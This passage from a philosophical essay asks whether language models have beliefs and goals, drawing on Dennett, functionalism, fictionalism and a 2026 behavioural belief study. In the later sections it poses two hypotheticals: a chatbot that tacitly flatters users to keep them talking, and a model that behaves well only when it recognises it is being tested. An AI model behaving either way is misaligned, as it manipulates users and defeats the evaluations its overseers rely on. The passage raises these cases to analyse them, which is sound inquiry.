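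He accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be too crude for AI systems and that researchers may need to design more precise categories. But he doubts that anyone could explain these systems without something close to goals and models of the world. For researchers who want to avoid disputes about whether AI has a mind, he suggests broader notions that do not require one. Under these notions, even a thermostat has the goal of reaching a set temperature. This makes the eliminativist's conclusion easy to avoid, but it also means we learn little about a language model from being told that it has goals.

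### The same search in a brain

Nobody has found a separate unit for each belief in the human brain either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Patricia Churchland's objection that it is hard to see where the brain could contain anything even remotely like the sentence structure of beliefs. Chalmers notes that we can log people's thoughts only piecemeal, mostly from their behaviour and occasionally from known links between brain states and attitudes. If the lack of such units showed that models have no beliefs, it would seem to show the same about people. A committed eliminativist can accept that, but most others will conclude that the lack of such units is not enough to show that models have no beliefs.

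The obvious reply is that we have independent evidence that people have beliefs. We seem to notice our own, and we predict one another's behaviour well by assuming them. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, agree that we have more evidence in the case of a person than a chatbot, because the person acts as we do and has a body like ours. They still think it is reasonable to attribute simple states such as beliefs to chatbots unless there is a specific reason not to.

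Churchland would accept less of this evidence. He argues that what people notice in themselves depends on the theory they have learned, and he compares certainty about one's own beliefs to ancient observers' certainty that they could see the sphere of the heavens turning. In his view, we are justified in attributing mental states to others only because doing so explains their behaviour better than the alternatives. Evidence of that kind could exist for a language model too.

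An invented example shows how much independent evidence matters. Suppose a search for units that match the concept of belief would find nothing 80 percent of the time if a system had beliefs, and 95 percent of the time if it had none. Someone who was 99 percent sure that people have beliefs should still be 98.8 percent sure after a failed search of the brain. Someone who started at 50 percent for a language model should drop to about 46 percent. These conclusions differ almost entirely because the starting points differ. A person who doubts that models have beliefs therefore needs a reason other than the failed search.

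The comparison with brains is limited, because researchers can record and change every number in a model, which nobody can do with the neurons in a living brain. As methods improve, failing to find a belief or goal in a model should therefore be stronger evidence of its absence than failing to find one in a brain. At present, the weaknesses of feature dictionaries cancel much of this advantage.

### If only some mental words fail

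A badly wrong theory can still be about something real. As Ramsey and colleagues point out, Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were wrong about the planets, not that the planets did not exist. Phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, turned out not to exist. No agreed amount of error separates the two kinds of case, and Ramsey and colleagues say that telling them apart is a matter of judgement. Stich himself later argued that the lack of a principled way to do so undermines eliminativism. The same difficulty affects anyone who claims that beliefs exist.

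Mental words could also fail one at a time, and in different ways. "Weed" refers to real plants, but botanists have no use for the category because it groups plants by whether gardeners dislike them. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that "emotion" is similar because it covers automatic reactions such as fear, more thoughtful states such as jealousy, and states shaped by culture, which probably depend on very different mechanisms. Ramsey calls this kind of failure "dissolution" and does not count it as eliminativism, because the members of the group are real even if the group isn't useful to science.

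If a model had four unrelated representations for bluffing, phishing, adultery and feints, "deception" might not name any single thing in the model. The model could still be capable of all four, but a safety team could not infer one from another, so it would learn little about phishing from a test that found no bluffing. This conclusion about testing is much narrower than the claim that the model deceives nobody, and it would hold whatever philosophers decided about belief.

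Other words may need revising. Someone who calls a model "afraid", for example, may be right about what triggers the matching state but wrong about how long it lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "revisionary materialism" for the view that folk psychology will survive in part, with some concepts changed and others dropped.

Some folk-psychological words would be hard to drop while keeping the others, since beliefs produce action only in combination with desires. If a model had states that tracked the truth but had no goals, those states would still explain why it gives correct answers. However, they could not explain its actions the way Marta's belief and desire together explain why she left her meeting.

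## Can belief and goal talk be true of a model with no matching features?

The eliminativist argument has the premise that beliefs and goals must be discrete inner states. Interpretivists and functionalists reject this premise, so on their views a model could have beliefs and goals even if none of its features matched one. Fictionalists think that talk of beliefs and goals can be useful without being literally true.

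### The program that wanted its queen out

In the 1970s Daniel Dennett heard the designer of one chess program complain that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet no line of the program's code stated this aim or anything close to it. Suppose the program scored positions partly by how many squares its pieces could reach. The queen can usually reach more squares than any other piece, so bringing it out would tend to raise the score, even without a rule telling the program to do so.

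For an interpretivist like Dennett, the designer's remark can still be true. To use the intentional stance, an observer works out what a system ought to believe, given its information, and what it ought to want, given its purposes. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever is rational given those beliefs and desires. On this view, if these predictions are reliable, the system has those beliefs and desires.

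This can make beliefs sound like a convenient fiction, which Dennett denied in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns". He discussed pictures of black and white stripes printed with different amounts of error. Suppose a picture has 900 dots and the printer has flipped 1 percent of them. Describing it dot by dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. Describing the stripes and listing the nine exceptions takes little more than 90 bits, because each exception can be located with ten bits. If the printer has flipped a quarter of the dots, an efficient code still needs only about 730 bits plus a short description of the stripes. If it has flipped half of them at random, there is no longer a pattern, because describing the stripes saves no bits.

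On Dennett's account, a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Belief talk picks out a real pattern if it describes behaviour much more briefly than a record of every action would, though with some errors. Two observers might use different patterns and make different errors, and Dennett accepted that there may be no further fact about which of them is right.

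Shevlin (2026) explains in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that Jerry Fodor thought belief talk works because beliefs are discrete structures in the brain. On Fodor's view, a system could behave exactly as if it had beliefs and still have none.

### Belief as a role

Functionalists say that a state is a belief because of what it does. David Lewis showed how to define mental words this way without circularity. One writes down what everyone knows about beliefs and desires, then replaces the mental words with variables. A small part of the result might be that there are states x and y such that seeing rain normally causes x, and x and y together normally cause a person to pick up an umbrella. Whatever states fit the whole description are the belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry.

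This definition doesn't require x to be a single unit. A parliamentary majority has the role of passing laws, but its members change from vote to vote and no one member is the majority. Similarly, hundreds of features could together play the role of one belief, and different features could do so on different occasions.

Functionalists also care about what happens inside a system. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would seem intelligent, but it would only look up answers. An interpretivist who considers only behaviour has to say that this machine has beliefs, but a functionalist can deny it because the machine's states don't combine to produce the replies.

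The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses an objection to Lewis based on the Capgras delusion, in which patients are convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. We can imagine a patient whose conviction feels just as strong but has lost all its usual connections to behaviour. If she believes that her husband is an impostor, a belief doesn't have to play its usual role. The objection is hard to apply to language models because nobody has independent evidence that they feel convinced of anything.

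Role-based definitions suit some mental words better than others. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, but they can do tasks that most people do by picturing objects. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. Shevlin calls concepts like imagery "deep" because whether they apply depends on how a system works inside. Shevlin counts emotions among the deep concepts and suggests that belief and desire are relatively "shallow". If that is right, a model could have a feature that matches "desperate" without being desperate, and it could believe something without having a matching feature.

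### Goals that no feature states

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an August 2024 post by the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, questions the hypothesis in its title. The hypothesis is that features are directions in activation space with specific functions, and that every mechanism in a model can be usefully broken down into them. A mechanism that is difficult to describe in these terms would count against it.

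The post also distinguishes explicit from tacit representations. In the chess program, the formula about squares is explicit and the aim of getting the queen out is tacit. A chatbot could also have a tacit goal, such as keeping people talking. Suppose it often praises the user, ends its replies with a question and leaves one topic open for later. A perfect dictionary might have latents for praise, questions and unfinished topics, but none for the goal itself. A safety team that searched the labels for that goal would find nothing, although the goal would predict the chatbot's behaviour well.

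A model may have a goal with no matching feature, but that doesn't justify attributing any goal to any model. The evidence for such a goal has to come from observations of the model's behaviour that could have counted against it.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Predictable behaviour alone does not justify attributing beliefs and goals to a system. A stone is predictable, and we could say that it wants to stay where it is, but we would learn nothing new by saying so. Wilder, a machine learning researcher, points out in a blog post that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour. A useful test therefore needs to specify in advance how a belief should affect decisions.

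In September, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran such a test for *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the first, the models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

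The researchers asked the model 16 separate questions about each case. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decision questions came from four problems, each worded in three ways. In one version of the screening problem, for example, the researchers told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 percent. In another, they told it that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. In the third, they offered it a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 20 percent. Someone who wanted the best average result would therefore change their decision at 20 percent in all three versions.

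Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. They call it a latent belief, but it is a statistical estimate from the model's answers and has nothing to do with the latents of a dictionary. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula amounts to

odds of acting = (odds of z / odds of t)ᵝ

The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). The threshold t is the degree of belief at which the model acts half the time, and β measures how sharply it switches between not acting and acting. If t is 20 percent and β is 2, a model would screen a patient 75 percent of the time when z is 30 percent, and 16 percent of the time when z is 10 percent. If β is 10, it would almost always screen the first patient and almost never the second. The formula has to be this simple, because a single number could encode any behaviour if it were allowed to affect each answer in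 any way.

They then estimated z for each new case from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Both figures were much lower for weaker models. Adding a second number or using a more flexible formula did not detectably improve the predictions. In Dennett's terms, 500 numbers and a few dozen shared settings gave a short, imperfect description of 8,000 answers.

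A harder test had wordings and subjects that were not used to fit the formula. The predictions still explained roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation for the most capable models, but became much less accurate for the weaker ones. The weaker models' probability thresholds also changed with the wording, and were often higher for accepting a bet than for the equivalent decision worded differently. For the best models, the probability they gave when asked had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

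A hospital's risk calculator would pass part of this test. It computes one probability from a patient's details, and a program that compared that probability with a threshold would be perfectly consistent, but few people would say it believes the patient is ill. The calculator couldn't handle Werewolf or a reworded rule, so the models' results on new subjects and wordings are better evidence of belief than their consistency is. The prompts also told the models to write out their reasoning before each answer, so a model may have worked out a new probability each time and then applied the rule. That would satisfy an interpretivist, but it wouldn't show that one lasting state had produced all 16 answers.

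It is also unclear whether the belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation with it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason five times about each of 30 cases per subject, then drew five probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation between estimates for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Conversations with the same model therefore tend to start from similar beliefs but can end up with different ones.

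### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede think research on a model's mind should start from behaviour in many contexts, and they give an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied how the fish responded to signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that such signals were mainly for communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they tested narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

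For a language model, the environment is the conversation. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request, the available tools and the text so far. Friedman and Duede describe a study by Geng and colleagues in which models gave their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then chose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted.

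Varying the context also helps to distinguish belief from acceptance, a difference that the philosopher Michael Bratman described. An engineer designing a footbridge may accept that a crowd will fill it, and calculate the load accordingly, without believing that one ever will. If a friend offers her a bet on tomorrow's visitors, she will drop the assumption. What she accepts depends on what is at stake, while her belief changes only with the evidence. A truth probe might respond to either state, because both can guide behaviour, occur across many subjects and be fairly consistent. This is why Friedman and Duede say that current probes can't distinguish them.

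Researchers could separate belief from acceptance by changing the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, then changing the evidence while keeping the stakes the same. Smolin and Wilder's experiment came close to the first half of this test, though it only described the stakes in a prompt. Missing a sick patient was 2 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a single z predicted the capable models' decisions across that range. We would expect this of a degree of belief, whereas an acceptance should come and go as the stakes change.

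The difficulty for probes may lie in the examples rather than the method, since a researcher could also vary the stakes while reading a truth probe. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this would be a research task in itself.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) rely on behaviour even more heavily. In *Going Whole Hog*, they start from ordinary observations of what ChatGPT does, such as answering questions, add assumptions about which mental capacities go together, and conclude that it is a complete cognitive agent. According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever also argue that mechanistic work is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. The assumptions about which capacities go together are the weak point. People who answer questions also want and remember things, but this may be a result of how people develop that doesn't carry over to models.

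### Is the behaviour stable enough?

On almost any theory, beliefs and desires have to guide action in a fairly stable way. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that language models meet this condition inconclusive, but think the evidence that models represent the world is strong. In one of their examples, researchers gave the text-only model GPT-3 numerical codes for a few shades of red. It could then predict the codes for blues, which suggests that its colour concepts were related to one another much as the colours are.

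They consider instability perhaps the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires, because slightly rewording a prompt can change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the agent playing chess today has no interest in yesterday's poem. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce behaviour that looks inconsistent.

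Coding agents are better evidence of stable goals because they plan long tasks, test their work and try again when a plan fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set these agents' goals, that each session starts afresh, and that training may produce competing tendencies with no clear order of priority. The first seems to me the weakest objection, since employees also get many of their goals from someone else.

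The lack of memory between sessions matters more, because a desire that ends with each conversation can't explain anything the model does in the next one.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question is easier for representationalists than for interpretivists, because behavioural evidence about models is limited while researchers have perfect access to their internal states. But the weaknesses of dictionaries still limit what that access reveals, and the behavioural evidence has improved. Two months later, Smolin and Wilder reported that capable models' decisions stay largely the same when the wording changes, though they did not test long conversations or changes of persona.

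### Whose story is it?

A fictionalist can accept all these predictions and still deny that the model believes anything. Toon (2016), in *Fictionalism and the folk*, defines mental fictionalism as the view that it is useful to talk as if mental states exist, even if they don't. That view applies to people too, whereas *Fictionalism about Personas* defends a narrower version about only the characters that language models produce.

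The paper compares three accounts of what happens when a model takes on a persona. Realists say the model has the persona's mental states, simulationists say it simulates the persona, and fictionalists say the persona is a fictional character that the model generates. The paper argues that realism can't explain how training would give a model such states, and that simulationism raises difficult conceptual questions if we take it literally. On the fictionalist account, "the Assistant wants to help" is like "Hamlet wants revenge", which is true in the play and helps an audience follow it. Interpretability researchers should therefore distinguish the model's properties from those of its characters.

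Shevlin objects that fiction normally has an author or an actor with a real mind. A character sounds angry because an actor intends to portray anger. If nothing about a model involves real beliefs or goals, fictionalists need another explanation of why predictions based on belief and goal talk work. They could say the model recombines text by people who had minds. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture after seeing only part of it. He thinks the comparison suits early models, which drifted between voices, but not current assistants, which keep a consistent character while they search the web, take in new information and work with other agents.

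This objection shows that something has to keep track of the facts and guide the text, but whatever does this need not share the character's beliefs and goals. So someone can be a fictionalist about the Assistant and still think the model has beliefs of its own.

Another reply to fictionalism is that useful posits are not fictions. A commenter on the blog pauldfr compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which we accept as real because the best theory of geology includes them. The commenter argues that if the best theory of a model's behaviour includes beliefs, those beliefs are equally real, even if the model has no structured inner representations.

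### Medieval chess

A prediction that doesn't rest on a mechanism may fail when conditions change. Suppose the chess program scores positions by reachable squares, and someone adapts it to medieval chess, in which the queen moved only one square diagonally. Anyone who relied on "it wants its queen out early" would now expect the wrong moves, while a programmer who had read the formula would know that the queen no longer reached more squares than other pieces. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues on related grounds that researchers can't determine whether a model is intelligent from good performance alone and have to study its inner workings.

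The problem is most serious for goals. A model that wants to help people and a model that wants to look helpful during tests would behave alike in every test that the second one recognised. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a statistician could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, provided that later situations resemble the tests. The second model could behave differently in later situations because it would not recognise them as tests.

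Interpretivists can reply that a better description of the chess program was available. "It wants its pieces to move freely" works for both kinds of chess, and an observer could have found it by watching more varied games. Friedman and Duede similarly call for severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. They accept that a result in one context may not hold in another, and they welcome the caution this requires. But that caution does little to help a company predict how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested.

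Knowledge of mechanisms doesn't always generalize to new cases either. Early truth probes failed on negated sentences, and function vectors for the same concept differed between question formats. Dennett thought that when a system malfunctions, we should turn from the intentional stance to its design or physics. Smolin and Wilder think their test complements mechanistic work because it specifies the behaviour that a mechanism should explain. If researchers found what encodes z inside a model, they could alter it and check whether all 16 answers changed together, then repeat the check in a situation unlike the original tests.

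### More than one real division

Pluralists about kinds think beliefs and features can both be correct ways of dividing up a model, just as there is more than one correct way to classify atoms. Chemists classify atoms by their number of protons, which groups uranium-235 with uranium-238, and the two react with other substances in almost the same way. Nuclear engineers have to distinguish them, because of the two only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction. Both classifications follow real differences between atoms, and each predicts things the other doesn't.

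Shevlin makes a similar point about eyes. The cells that detect light respond with opposite electrical changes in vertebrates and insects. The vertebrate mechanism is essential to a theory of vertebrate vision, but a theory of animal vision needs a broader category. Some psychologists define belief by how human beliefs work, including a tendency to grow stronger over time if left alone. Models probably have no beliefs in that sense, but models and people might both belong to a broader kind.

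A kind broad enough to include the chess program might tell us nothing interesting about people or language models. Shevlin replies that the program's belief-like states concern only chess, while a language model's cover almost every subject and can combine to produce new conclusions. He also suggests that belief varies along several scales, such as how readily it responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other beliefs. Patients with the Capgras delusion often don't draw the obvious consequences of what they say, and some philosophers place their state between belief and imagination. A model whose answers change in response to new evidence, but revert when the conversation ends, might rank high on one scale and low on another.

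Smolin and Wilder's results support using "degree of belief" for one purpose, predicting simple decisions by capable models. They provide much less evidence about "goal", because the researchers stated the rule or the payoffs in 12 of the 13 decisions. An engineer who wants to know why a model misspelt a word may need to examine its features rather than its beliefs.
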